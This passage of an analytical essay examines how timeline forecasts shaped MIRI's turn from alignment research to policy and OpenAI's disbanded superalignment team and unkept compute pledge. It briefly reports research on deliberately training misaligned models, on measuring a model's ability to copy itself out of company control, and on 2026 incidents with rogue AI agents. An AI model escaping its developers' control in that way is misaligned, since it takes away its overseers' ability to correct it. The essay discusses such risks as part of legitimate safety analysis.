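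| October 2023 | MIRI says technical research is no longer its top priority |
| January 2024 | MIRI explains its new strategy |
| May 2024 | MIRI publishes its communications strategy |
| June 2024 | The agent foundations team leaves |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |

### The retreat from research

MIRI says it made the first cuts in late 2020 and 2021. This is consistent with its spending, which fell about 30%, from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. According to Roko, a forum user, MIRI had 11 people on its payroll and about $20 million in assets at the end of 2022. It had kept its agent foundations team without trying to expand it, and still gave some support to the research it had begun in 2017. During these years, it also debated other alignment researchers and wrote up its views.

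In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. On April Fools' Day 2022 he announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy for MIRI, on the premise that humanity would not solve alignment. Readers disagreed about how much of it was a joke. In June he published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gave many reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. One was that the leading developers could only delay the danger by agreeing not to build AGI, unless progress in chips and algorithms stopped worldwide.

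In a 2022 online discussion, a MIRI employee explained the retreat by saying that Soares and Yudkowsky felt their research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to work on. The employee said they also thought timelines were too short for MIRI's existing projects, given how slowly those were going. The employee had not checked this account with either man, but gave it before ChatGPT's release, so the events of 2023 can't have influenced it.

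The same employee wrote that trying to solve alignment directly was still the most useful thing the world could do, and that MIRI wanted to fund anyone whose ideas had even a slight chance of working. So in 2022 MIRI's leaders already had short timelines and had lost faith in their own research, but they had not turned to governments.

### What happened in 2023

On Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, Yudkowsky said that ChatGPT was not dangerous. He thought the big leap had been GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and he had been alarmed about the direction of the field since 2015. When the hosts asked how close the world was to an AI that could build smarter successors, he said he had no way of knowing. He does not seem to have learned much from ChatGPT about when AGI would arrive. The hosts recorded a warning that listeners should skip the episode unless they were ready for an existential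 crisis.

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in TIME for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs. Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, reports that the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and prompted worried questions at a White House press briefing. In May the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

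Malo Bourgon, who had run MIRI's daily business for years, became chief executive on a trial basis in February and officially in June. In October, MIRI (2023) announced that technical research was no longer its top priority. In *Written statement*, submitted to a group of US senators that November, Bourgon (2023) still introduced MIRI as an organization that studied the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened the meeting by asking everyone for their probability of an AI doomsday. Bourgon wrote afterwards that at the start of the year, MIRI would not have predicted this level of interest.

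### The reasons MIRI gave

Bourgon set out the reasons in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and the "moderate success" of its communications had given it more hope in that kind of work. He then listed three developments from 2023:

- GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT) and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected.
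- The public and policymakers had been more receptive than MIRI expected to arguments about extinction, and had responded fairly sensibly.
- Many groups, including AI researchers, had begun to take the risk of extinction more seriously.

Only the first concerns timelines, and Bourgon qualified it heavily. He wrote that MIRI "already had short timelines" and that the new models made "some of us" even more pessimistic. These staff now found it more plausible that someone could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. This is a reason to expect AGI sooner, but he didn't say how much sooner.

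The phrase "in time" combines an estimate of how long alignment will take with an estimate of how long researchers have, and MIRI has stressed each at different times. In June 2024, it stressed the closer deadline, explaining that Soares and Yudkowsky had become more pessimistic about agent foundations as AI capabilities progressed rapidly (MIRI, 2024). Later that year, it stressed the slow pace of the work, telling potential donors that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". Both explanations could be true.

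In a footnote, Bourgon gave the results of a fall 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers. Their median forecast for the arrival of AGI, as defined in a Metaculus question, was 9 years, and the mean was 14.6. A majority predicted less than ten years, but one predicted 52, which accounts for much of the difference between the mean and the median.

The poll confirms that MIRI's researchers had short timelines, but not that their timelines had shortened, because MIRI's 2017 announcement gave no figure for comparison. The researchers also answered after Bourgon's appointment and the first months of public outreach, so the poll can't show what the leaders believed when they chose the new direction. It would help to know whether the researcher who expected AGI in 52 years supported the change, since that person drew a very different conclusion about dates from the same events.

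### Four explanations and when each would have taken effect

Shorter timelines, failed research, a more receptive public and discouraged leaders could each explain part of what happened. They predict different things about timing.

| Explanation | Prediction | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter timelines | Leaders shorten their forecasts, then cut slow research and move to something quicker | Unclear for 2020, because MIRI published no forecast; weak for 2023, when timelines were already short |
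| Failed research | Cuts follow poor results, whatever happens outside MIRI | Well for the retreat; it doesn't explain the choice of policy |
| More receptive public | Little policy work before 2023, then rapid growth | Well for the turn to policy; it can't explain the retreat |
| Discouraged leaders | Leaders stop their own research and drift until something gives them hope | Well for the two years without a plan |

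MIRI began cutting back its research about two years before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have prompted the change, as the most popular version of the timelines explanation claims. An earlier development could have. GPT-3 appeared a few months before the cuts began, and Kokotajlo shortened his forecast by about twenty years in 2020. MIRI's leaders might have done something similar without announcing it. But when Soares explained the failure in December 2020, he wrote about a deadline without saying that it had moved.

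Failed research and discouragement are hard to separate as reasons for the change, since MIRI's leaders were discouraged largely because their research had failed. In 2022, however, MIRI was still looking for people with new ideas and wanted hundreds of them to try different approaches, which suggests that its leaders did not think alignment research was hopeless in general. Soares and Yudkowsky seem to have run out of ideas they wanted to pursue themselves.

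When MIRI announced the change of leadership, Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had seen few hopeful paths. He said this had changed somewhat because wider awareness of AI was opening up "new social and political possibilities". He thought Bourgon was better placed to use them, and described the handover as mostly a recognition of how MIRI already worked. He did not mention timelines. His admission of low morale deserves more weight than a statement about urgency, because it went against MIRI's interest and organizations rarely include such admissions in public accounts of their strategy.

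ChatGPT and GPT-4 look very much like common causes, since they made some of MIRI's staff expect AGI sooner and also made journalists, senators and the public willing to listen. These outsiders may have become willing partly because their own timelines shortened. A senator who had never thought about AGI, or had assumed it was a century away, had far more reason to reconsider in 2023 than Yudkowsky did.

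If GPT-4 had surprised MIRI's staff but the public had taken no notice, MIRI would have had even less time for research, and a campaign for an international treaty would still have looked hopeless. Bourgon wrote that until recently MIRI had placed much more hope in technical solutions than in such an agreement, despite how little technical progress there had been. If instead the public had become alarmed but GPT-4 had been only as good as the staff expected, MIRI would still have had short timelines and no research program its leaders believed in, but it would also have had a public willing to listen, and it would very probably have made the same move. In terms of the earlier example of a research group choosing between research and a campaign, MIRI's forecast was already short, and the campaign's prospects improved.

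MIRI's move to policy had little to do with money. It held no formal fundraiser between 2019 and 2025, and it had enough in reserve for about two years of spending when it explained the new strategy to donors at the end of 2024. It told them it didn't know whether the people who had funded its alignment research would also fund policy work.

### Dissent inside MIRI and objections from outside

MIRI included in the announcement one disagreement, from its research manager, Lisa Thiergart. She thought that MIRI could help with communications and policy in the short term, but that research would remain its greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial research effort, hire more people for experimental work, and concentrate on technical questions that regulators needed answered, such as how to write safety standards. She expected persuading scientific advisers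 and decision-makers at AI companies to achieve more than public philosophical arguments, and doubted that governments would pass substantial regulation within one to three years.

Her objection concerned MIRI's skills and audience, and did not depend on AGI being further away than her colleagues thought. Someone whose median estimate for AGI was nine years away could easily hold the same view. MIRI also took some of her advice by setting up a technical governance team, which began with Thiergart and one other researcher.

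Several outsiders doubted that MIRI was suited to politics. It had hired people for their technical ability, and they now had to persuade officials. MIRI's own staff had some of the same doubts, and one wrote in 2023 that direct discussions with policymakers were well outside MIRI's expertise. Gretta Duleba, its communications manager, accepted that Yudkowsky's line in TIME about destroying a rogue data center by airstrike was badly worded. In the communications strategy that MIRI (2024) published in May, she admitted that the organization was new to this work and very likely making mistakes.

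Duleba rejected the advice to be more diplomatic. She wrote that other groups were already bargaining and building coalitions, and that many people in them agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. She thought legislators would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned AI would kill everyone, including their children. If she is right, MIRI's inexperience matters less than it would for a group that relied on trading favors in a legislature.

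Other critics worried about the effect on researchers. One commenter on the January announcement wrote that by "giving up", MIRI had demoralized young people who might have solved the problem. Another, who had also found the news demoralizing, replied that people should do what they think will work, even if a false hope would motivate others more. A third pointed out that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, which is very little evidence that the problem is too hard. Physicists in the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they thought carried light, before Einstein dispensed with it in a few months.

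If conceptual progress comes in sudden jumps, as this last objection holds, a nine-year median timeline leaves time for a breakthrough, and the field's slow record is little evidence of whether one will come. MIRI's leaders could accept this commenter's forecast and still choose differently because they expected less of research.

Matthew Barnett, a frequent critic, objected that MIRI's theory makes almost no predictions that anyone could check before the disaster it forecasts. Defenders replied that end points are sometimes easier to predict than the steps toward them, just as a beginner playing a strong chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single move. Kokotajlo added that the rival theories mostly predict the same events until it is too late, so the complaint applies equally to the optimists. Even if he is right, outsiders have few ways to tell when MIRI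 ought to change its mind.

### What MIRI has done since 2024

Duleba wrote that the goal of the communications strategy was to "Shut it Down", meaning to end the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. She wrote that time was running out. As an intermediate step, MIRI asked governments and companies to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development if they later decide to.

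MIRI's choice of projects doesn't suggest extreme haste. Duleba distinguished durable work, such as books and a website, from quick reactions to the news, and put the durable work first because it would bring the most benefit over time. The book came out sixteen months later. Someone who expected AGI within two years would probably have chosen differently, but the choice is reasonable for someone whose median estimate is nine years.

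MIRI ended its slowest research in June 2024, when it parted with the agent foundations team. It had considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as a separate group with its own funding. One of the researchers, abramdemski (2024), wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. He planned to continue the work if he could find funding.

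MIRI said it made the change because alignment research was unlikely to produce significant results soon enough. This fits the prediction that short timelines should hurt slow projects most. But several readers objected that the halt MIRI was campaigning for would give slow research the time it lacked. One argued that the benefit of a delay depends on its length multiplied by the rate of progress in alignment, so a delay without research achieves nothing.

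A MIRI employee answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The employee still thought the work did more good than harm. This answer makes the deadline seem a less likely reason for the team's departure. If time had been the only problem, MIRI would have had good reason to keep the team ready for the halt it was trying to bring about.

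The 2025 book argues, without giving a date, that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's governance researchers compare several possible futures and judge that only one, in which countries build an off switch and halt development, avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. They reject a light-touch approach, a race by one country to control AI worldwide, and a standoff in which countries sabotage each other's projects.

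At the end of 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, seeking $6 million to continue its established strategy. It had about seven people working on communications and planned to hire more. It told donors that members of Congress had found the book valuable and that Bourgon had just testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. Because these claims come from a fundraising appeal, they are better evidence that MIRI had gained access to politicians than that it had influenced them. In the appeal, MIRI described the next few years as a possibly important window of opportunity but gave no forecast for superintelligence.

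MIRI kept its strategy through 2025, when many public AI timelines lengthened. This is weak evidence about its motives, because there is no sign that its leaders' own timelines lengthened. In May 2026, Bourgon was still discussing an international agreement on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026).

MIRI's newest statements, from autumn 2026, again begin with the state of public debate. One opens with the resignation of Jacob Coxon, calls from AI executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, and a series of incidents with rogue AI systems. Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned because he thought the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly (Huamani, 2026). Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky all endorsed another statement, which begins with the point that people in policy have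 only recently learned of the danger.

### Whether the case for a halt needs a short timeline

MIRI still mentions time, but usually to compare the pace of alignment research with that of AI development. On its current history page, MIRI says that researchers are not on track to solve alignment before companies build smarter-than-human AI. It also mentions timing there when describing its 2017 and 2020 changes, but for 2023 it cites only the wider discussion of extinction risk that followed ChatGPT.

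A comparison like this one can still favor a halt under a much longer forecast. Soares and Yudkowsky think people should not attempt alignment at their current level of intelligence and should first find ways to make humans smarter. If that took 40 years and the smarter humans then needed 20 more to solve alignment, a halt would be necessary even if superintelligence were 60 years away. Moving its expected arrival from 9 years away to 30 would therefore make the campaign less urgent without removing the reason for it. The same change would matter more to colleagues who expect more of ordinary researchers.

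MIRI's condition for ending a halt also does not include a date. Bourgon wrote that a halt should last until humanity understands these AI systems far better and can keep them away from reckless or malicious people. An alignment breakthrough could meet the first part of that condition, but a forecast that advanced AI will arrive later could not.

Some people support the same policy without sharing MIRI's pessimism or relying on a timeline. One commenter on the January 2024 announcement estimated a 50% chance of disaster from failed alignment and another 50% chance if alignment succeeded, for a total of 75%. The commenter thought that was more than enough to justify a pause and worried that MIRI's overconfidence might discredit everyone else who wanted one.

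### The role of the forecast

MIRI's long-held belief in short timelines probably helped end its alignment research, along with poor results and its leaders' discouragement. The further shortening of timelines in 2023 had a smaller role. It gave some staff another reason to agree with the change to policy work, and may have made MIRI move faster. It seems about 85% likely that MIRI would have turned to policy that year without this shortening, provided the public had reacted to ChatGPT in the same way. The new audience that reaction created was almost certainly necessary, because for two years MIRI had believed timelines were short and had no better plan, yet had not campaigned for a halt.

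MIRI's explanation therefore holds up fairly well, largely because MIRI claimed less for its forecast than people often assume. But almost all the evidence comes from MIRI itself, and much of it dates from after the decision. A forecast its leaders made in 2021 or 2022 could change this assessment. If they expected AGI to take another 25 years, for example, Bourgon's statement that they already had short timelines would be wrong, and GPT-4 would have mattered much more than he suggested.

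## OpenAI's four-year superalignment goal

On July 5, 2023, while MIRI was moving away from alignment research, OpenAI promised to do much more of it and set itself the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" by mid-2027. Outsiders can check more of this case than of MIRI's because OpenAI specified a deadline and an amount of computing power, and because journalists and lawyers later questioned several of the people involved.

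### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI's announcement gave its forecast in a single sentence, which said that superintelligence seemed far off but "could arrive this decade". That wording is consistent with either a 10% or a 70% chance of superintelligence before 2030. In a footnote, Leike and Sutskever wrote that they were very uncertain how fast the technology would develop over the next few years. This uncertainty affected their choice of target as well as their schedule. They chose to aim at superintelligence, the harder target, instead of AGI because a method that could control only AGI would soon be inadequate if progress was fast.

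To build its automated alignment researcher, OpenAI first needed a way to train it on work that people find hard to judge, and hoped that other AI systems could help the human judges. The company would then search the trained model automatically for bad behavior and for warning signs in its internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

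OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", for use over four years. Leike told AXRP that the total included both what the company could already use and what it had ordered. The team wanted this much because it mainly hoped to use computing power to do alignment research. It had about 20 people, and Leike doubted that it would pass 100 within the four years, but once an AI system could do the research, OpenAI could expand the work by buying more chips.

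In the announcement, OpenAI also said that solving the problem would include convincing other machine learning and safety researchers that the team had solved it.

### Why four years

Leike gave AXRP three reasons for the deadline. Two were that the goal had to be ambitious and had to feel achievable. The third, the only one that depends on a forecast, was that the result had to come soon enough to be useful even if AI progressed very fast.

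He worked backward from mid-2027. By mid-2026, the team wanted to have mostly finished the automated alignment researcher, if AI models were capable enough by then. By mid-2025, it wanted to know which techniques would make such a system trustworthy, so that the remaining work would be overwhelmingly engineering. That left roughly two years to answer the open research questions.

If AI progress slowed, there might be no model good enough to do alignment research. The team had already tried GPT-4 and found that it wasn't smart enough to be much use. A slowdown would make the project take longer, but "for the best reasons", because superintelligence would also be further away. If progress sped up, the team might conclude that it had less than four years, and would have to adapt its plan.

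The deadline was a planning date, so neither outcome would have made it a failed prediction. The forecast limited the choice of date, since a ten-year plan would finish too late if superintelligence arrived within the decade. But a three-year or five-year plan would also have fit the forecast, and OpenAI seems to have picked four years because it sounded hard but possible.

A shorter timeline also affects this plan differently from the 15-year research program in the worked example. That program only loses time when AGI moves closer. Leike's plan loses time too, but its main tool, the automated researcher, is available earlier because the very capable AI model it requires also arrives sooner. If such a model arrives in 2026 and superintelligence in 2029, the automated researcher has three years to work. If both arrive twenty years later, it still has three years, although the human team has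 had much longer to prepare. Moving both dates together therefore changes the case for the plan much less than it changes the schedule.

The gap between the two dates matters more. Leike thought it "reasonably likely" that AI would improve extremely quickly once it reached roughly human level. He argued that human researchers could not keep up with such a jump, but that automated ones might do thousands of years' worth of work in a week. This is a forecast about how fast AI would improve, so someone who expects AGI in 2060 could share it.

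There might also be no stage at which AI can do alignment research but is not yet dangerous. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised the objection that an AI system able to do original alignment research must be creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about misalignment, which already sounds dangerous. Leike answered that nobody knows the order in which models will acquire these skills. He said his team could measure, for example, how well a model could copy itself out of the company's control, and compare that with how much it helped with research.

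### What was new in 2023

Almost a year earlier, three months before ChatGPT's release, Leike and two colleagues had described much the same plan in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022).

| | August 2022 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | An AI system aligned well enough to help solve all other alignment problems | A roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, which then helps align superintelligence |
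| Need for new ideas | Probably not needed for a system that could substantially advance the research | Scientific and technical breakthroughs needed for superintelligence |
| Robustness and study of models' internal workings | OpenAI "currently underinvested" | Part of the plan |
| Forecast | None | Superintelligence could arrive this decade |
| Deadline | None | Four years |
| Computing power | No pledge | 20% of the amount secured to date |
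| Leadership | Leike was one of three coauthors | Sutskever, the chief scientist, joined Leike as co-leader |

In 2022 Leike and his coauthors wrote that they didn't know when OpenAI's models would be capable enough to contribute meaningfully to alignment research, but that it was important to start early. So they had chosen the approach without committing to a date. The main additions in 2023 were the deadline, the computing power and Sutskever's involvement.

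Some of the change was a reorganization that followed ChatGPT's success. Half of the old alignment team had worked on aligning OpenAI's most capable current models, and the other half on problems that had not arisen yet. Leike explained that once ChatGPT became a big product, the work on current models spread across other teams and came to involve probably more than a hundred people. The half working on future problems became the superalignment team. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike said that most of the previous alignment team had joined it.

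Leike also told AXRP that over the previous two years he had become significantly more optimistic that alignment was a practical problem people could just work on, which is a good reason to spend more on it. Neither he nor Sutskever said in the announcement that they now expected superintelligence sooner than they had in 2022.

OpenAI would very probably have pursued automated alignment research even if its leaders had expected superintelligence in 2050, because it had adopted that approach without attaching a date to it. They seem much less likely to have set a four-year deadline or promised a fifth of the company's computing power, since chips would be far cheaper by the 2040s and they would lose little by waiting. A belief in short timelines was therefore probably necessary for the timing and scale of the effort, but it is unclear whether a recent change in that belief was also necessary.

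### Recruitment, reputation and bargaining

OpenAI had other reasons to announce a close deadline and a large compute commitment. It used the announcement to recruit, telling machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch!" A famous co-leader and ample compute were good ways to attract them. But the team hardly grew. Leike expected about 30 people by the end of 2023, and about 25 remained when OpenAI disbanded the team the following May. This is only weak evidence against recruitment as a motive, since OpenAI may have tried and failed to hire, and Leike expected most of the growth to come from AI.

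Concern for reputation explains the size of OpenAI's 20% compute pledge better than it explains the four-year deadline. Leike told AXRP that he and his colleagues wanted a figure large enough to show they were serious, but that a much larger one would have made people ask whether OpenAI could still train leading models. He didn't know how much compute the team would need.

OpenAI expected that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and admitted that it couldn't control one, which gave people a reason to ask it to stop. The entrepreneur Liron Shapira did so that month in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. The research plan also helped OpenAI answer this criticism, because a well-funded team and a deadline let it acknowledge the danger while continuing to build.

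Internal bargaining is harder to see from outside, but several details fit it. AIwire reported that when the announcement came out, Leike wrote that he was "impressed that OpenAI is willing to allocate resources at this scale". People don't usually say that about a decision they controlled. He also told AXRP that if the team needed more than 20%, it would have to go back and ask for it. A written, public promise would have strengthened the team's position in any later argument over chips.

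Sutskever may have wanted such a promise more than most. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. He confirmed that he had been thinking about removing Sam Altman, the chief executive, for at least a year before the board voted to do so in November 2023, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He was therefore already considering it eight months before the superalignment announcement. Someone who already distrusted Altman would have had good reason to want a public commitment. There is no direct evidence that Sutskever thought this way, and even if he did, he could also have believed the announcement's claims about superintelligence.

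All of these motives are compatible with a sincere forecast, and different people held them. Leike and Sutskever needed chips, while the executives who approved the pledge had to consider the company's reputation. OpenAI announced the pledge as a company, so the announcement does not show whose reasons were decisive.

### How the team ended

Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and personally gave him the news. OpenAI's staff rebelled, the company rehired Altman, and Sutskever lost his seat on the board. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that Sutskever never returned to work and from then on played no part in directing the superalignment team. In December the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising superintelligence. One of Kahn's sources said a lack of computing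 power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure on May 14, 2024 (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). Leike left the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team ten months into its planned four years. In public posts, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), he also complained that the company was investing too little in learning to control AI systems much smarter than people.

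Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had much more to do. He and Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described an approach that relied more on rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was developing and less on theories about how to make later models safe. They and Leike may have honestly disagreed about method, but that doesn't explain the shortage of chips very well, because Leike's team had also planned experiments on current models and wanted the chips for them.

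OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into its wider research division. This had some advantages, since Leike had said that working closely with other teams would show his team whether its methods were useful for aligning the next model. But the researchers no longer had a leader who could defend a separate budget. Holmes, writing in The Information two weeks later, thought critics had good reason to be skeptical, partly because the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman.

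In his farewell post, quoted by Fortune (2024), Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman and its other leaders. Two years later he testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence of what he called Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". The farewell post is therefore poor evidence of what he thought of the company's leadership. In a deposition in October 2025, he said that he had left because he had "a big new vision", according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. He then founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. His testimony gives a reason for distrusting Altman, but it doesn't establish that he left because of a dispute over the team's resources.

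Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified at the same trial that the company had shifted its focus from research toward products. According to the Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, she said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband both the superalignment team and another long-term safety group, the AGI Readiness team. But OpenAI had already disbanded the superalignment team in May 2024. Campbell may have misremembered the date, the reporter may have summarized her testimony inaccurately, or part of the team may have remained after May.

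A jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit against OpenAI (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about the company's conversion, so the verdict doesn't settle anything about superalignment.

### How OpenAI broke the pledge

The six people who told Kahn that the team never got anything close to its 20% spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares. Their accounts may not be independent, since colleagues talk to each other, but Leike's public complaint supports them. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

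The terms of the pledge were vague. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether the team would get 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of it in the fourth year. Under the last schedule, the company owed the team very little by May 2024. OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment, and said it expected many teams to contribute. The company could argue that the pledge doesn't expire until July 2027.

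Low use in the first year would not have been suspicious by itself, because some of the chips were still on order and Leike had said that his team needed to work out how to spend the resources wisely. But OpenAI's researchers could request extra computing power between quarterly budgets, and Kahn's sources said that executives routinely turned down the superalignment team's requests even though its total was far below 20%. These refusals are much more damaging than the low use, because a company that was saving most of the allocation for 2027 could still have granted some of the requests in 2023. Other teams may also have been short of chips, so it would help to know how often the executives refused them.

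The pledge should also have become easier to keep, because it was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and the company kept buying more. If its total had doubled every year, a yearly allocation equal to 20% of the 2023 amount would have taken up 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three.

Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the fight over Altman's job in November, when the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. The sixth said the team had faced the same shortage since it began in July. If the shortage began in November, the executives may have meant to honor the pledge until its main defender lost a power struggle, but if it began in July, they may never have planned to honor it.

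### What the broken pledge shows about motives

The broken pledge is strong evidence that OpenAI did not follow the announced plan when allocating its computing power. If OpenAI had been treating mid-2027 as a real deadline for solving a problem that could lead to human extinction, it would not have refused the responsible team's requests so often.

The trouble Leike's team had getting computing power is weaker evidence that the executives doubted the forecast. Someone who expects superintelligence within the decade may think it vital to build the next model before a competitor does, and want every chip for that. Altman and Brockman could have accepted "this decade" and still ranked Leike's research below training or testing new models. A short timeline makes computing power more valuable for several purposes, and a company that expects one still has to choose among them.

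The superalignment team's fate seems to have depended much more on who held power inside OpenAI than on forecasts of when superintelligence would arrive. Longer timelines did not end the project, since forecasts were generally getting shorter in 2024 and neither Leike nor Altman and Brockman said that superintelligence had moved further away. If the forecast alone had been keeping the team in existence, the team should have survived.

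There is good evidence that Leike, one of the team's founders, cared about the research. He criticized the company in public even though, as Kahn reported, its exit agreements allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who did so. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, told Bloomberg that people interested in safety, like Sutskever, had wanted significant resources for it, while people interested in profits, like Altman, had not. Hinton didn't work at OpenAI, however, and the evidence shows a less clear division between the two groups.

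Leike's resignation makes it less likely that he cited the danger only for show, but it is very little evidence of how much the date mattered to him. He had worked on related problems for years, including four at DeepMind, and would probably have wanted more chips for alignment research even if he had expected superintelligence in 2050.

### Whether the deadline constrained OpenAI

Skinner argues that people must act within the limits of the reasons they profess, which suggests that such a specific promise should have restrained OpenAI. It did so only slightly. OpenAI disbanded the team anyway, but critics could compare its conduct with the figure it had promised. If OpenAI had promised only "substantial resources", Kahn would have had a much weaker basis for reporting a broken promise, and Leike's complaint would have been his word against the company's.

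It was easier to hold OpenAI to its 20% compute pledge than to its 2027 deadline. People with inside knowledge could tell within a year that the team wasn't getting 20%, but no one could say in 2024 that OpenAI had missed a 2027 deadline. OpenAI's announcement didn't include the milestones for mid-2025 and mid-2026. Leike gave them in an interview as aims he would like to reach, so critics had little to judge progress against in the intervening years.

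When Filan asked what would happen if the team missed the deadline, Leike said it would have to tell the public, because "we are accountable to that goal". He and Sutskever have since left, and the team they led no longer exists. Leike's promise is much less useful if nobody has taken over responsibility for reporting a failure.

### The research intern and the approach of mid-2027

In October 2025 Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, and he called these new goals the "core thrust" of the company's research program, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The full researcher would handle entire research projects on its own (Harvey 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*).

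OpenAI reached the first target on time. On September 6, 2026, it announced that it had a system that could complete well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every human workday.

| Date | Leike's aim in 2023 | What OpenAI had done |
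|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Know how to align an automated alignment researcher; mostly engineering left | Disbanded the team a year earlier |
| Mid-2026 | Automated alignment researcher mostly finished | Announced a general research intern in September |
| Mid-2027 | Core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment solved | Aims for a full AI researcher by March 2028 |

Leike's 2023 plan required AI models that could do useful research by about 2026, and OpenAI has them. But he had divided an alignment researcher's work into two kinds. The first was ordinary machine learning, such as designing and running experiments, which he expected AI companies to automate whatever his team did. The second was deciding which alignment problems to study and which approaches were promising. He saw his team's job as speeding up automation of this second kind, because otherwise AI would accelerate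 work on more powerful systems without doing enough for alignment.

OpenAI's figures don't show how close it is to automating alignment research. The 3.1 workdays cover its whole research organization, not just alignment work. If an agent's workday were equal to a person's, agents would be supplying about 76% of the total effort, but Leike wanted AI to take over at least 99% of the tasks. Even 76% would be too high. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, and people still decide what needs doing.

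The two goals also differ in who judges success. In 2023 the superalignment team was supposed to convince outside researchers, whereas in 2026 OpenAI used its own metrics to decide that it had built an intern. Self-assessment is less of a problem here than it would be for alignment, because customers and competitors quickly find out whether an AI system can do research, but they may not notice that a system is misaligned until it does harm.

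In August 2026, OpenAI split up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. It had already disbanded its superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. Several safety leaders have also left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

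There is also some evidence that safety concerns influence OpenAI's decisions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, called this limited evidence that the nonprofit overseeing the company is trying to do its job. OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models in 2026 after an incident with a group of its AI agents. Altman has since said that safety, not business pressure, must set the company's pace, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

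These measures fit the approach that Altman and Brockman described when Leike left, which was to test each new model closely and hold it back if necessary. Delaying a model gives researchers more time, but they still have to find a way to control systems much smarter than people. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of adopting a fixed delay. That is almost the reverse of the 2023 plan, in which OpenAI set a deadline and hoped to finish the research by then.

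At the end of November 2026, Altman and Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI has not announced that it has solved superintelligence alignment, and it would need such limits much less if it had. Seven months remain before the deadline that Leike and Sutskever set.

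## 80,000 Hours and the test of a lengthened forecast

Of the three organizations, only 80,000 Hours has said publicly that its forecast lengthened after it changed strategy. That makes it the best case for applying the reversal test to an organization's own forecast, although it published few numbers.

### What it stopped and what it kept

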